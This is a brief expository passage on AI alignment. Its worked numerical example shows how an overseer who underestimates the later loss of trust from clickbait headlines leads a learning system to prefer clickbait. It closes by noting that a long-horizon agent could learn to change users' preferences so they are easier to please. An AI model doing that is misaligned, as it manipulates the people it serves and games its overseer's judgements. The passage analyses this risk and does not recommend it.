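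Even an honest overseer with steady standards may forecast badly. Suppose a clickbait headline scores 3 for immediate engagement and an honest one scores 2, but the clickbait will later lose 4 through reduced trust. An overseer who foresees the whole loss gives the clickbait −1, so the system chooses the honest headline. An overseer who expects a loss of only 0.5 gives it 2.5, so the system chooses the clickbait, however many such judgements it learns from. An agent with a longer horizon could discover the full loss from experience, but it could also discover that some users are easier to please once it has changed what they want.
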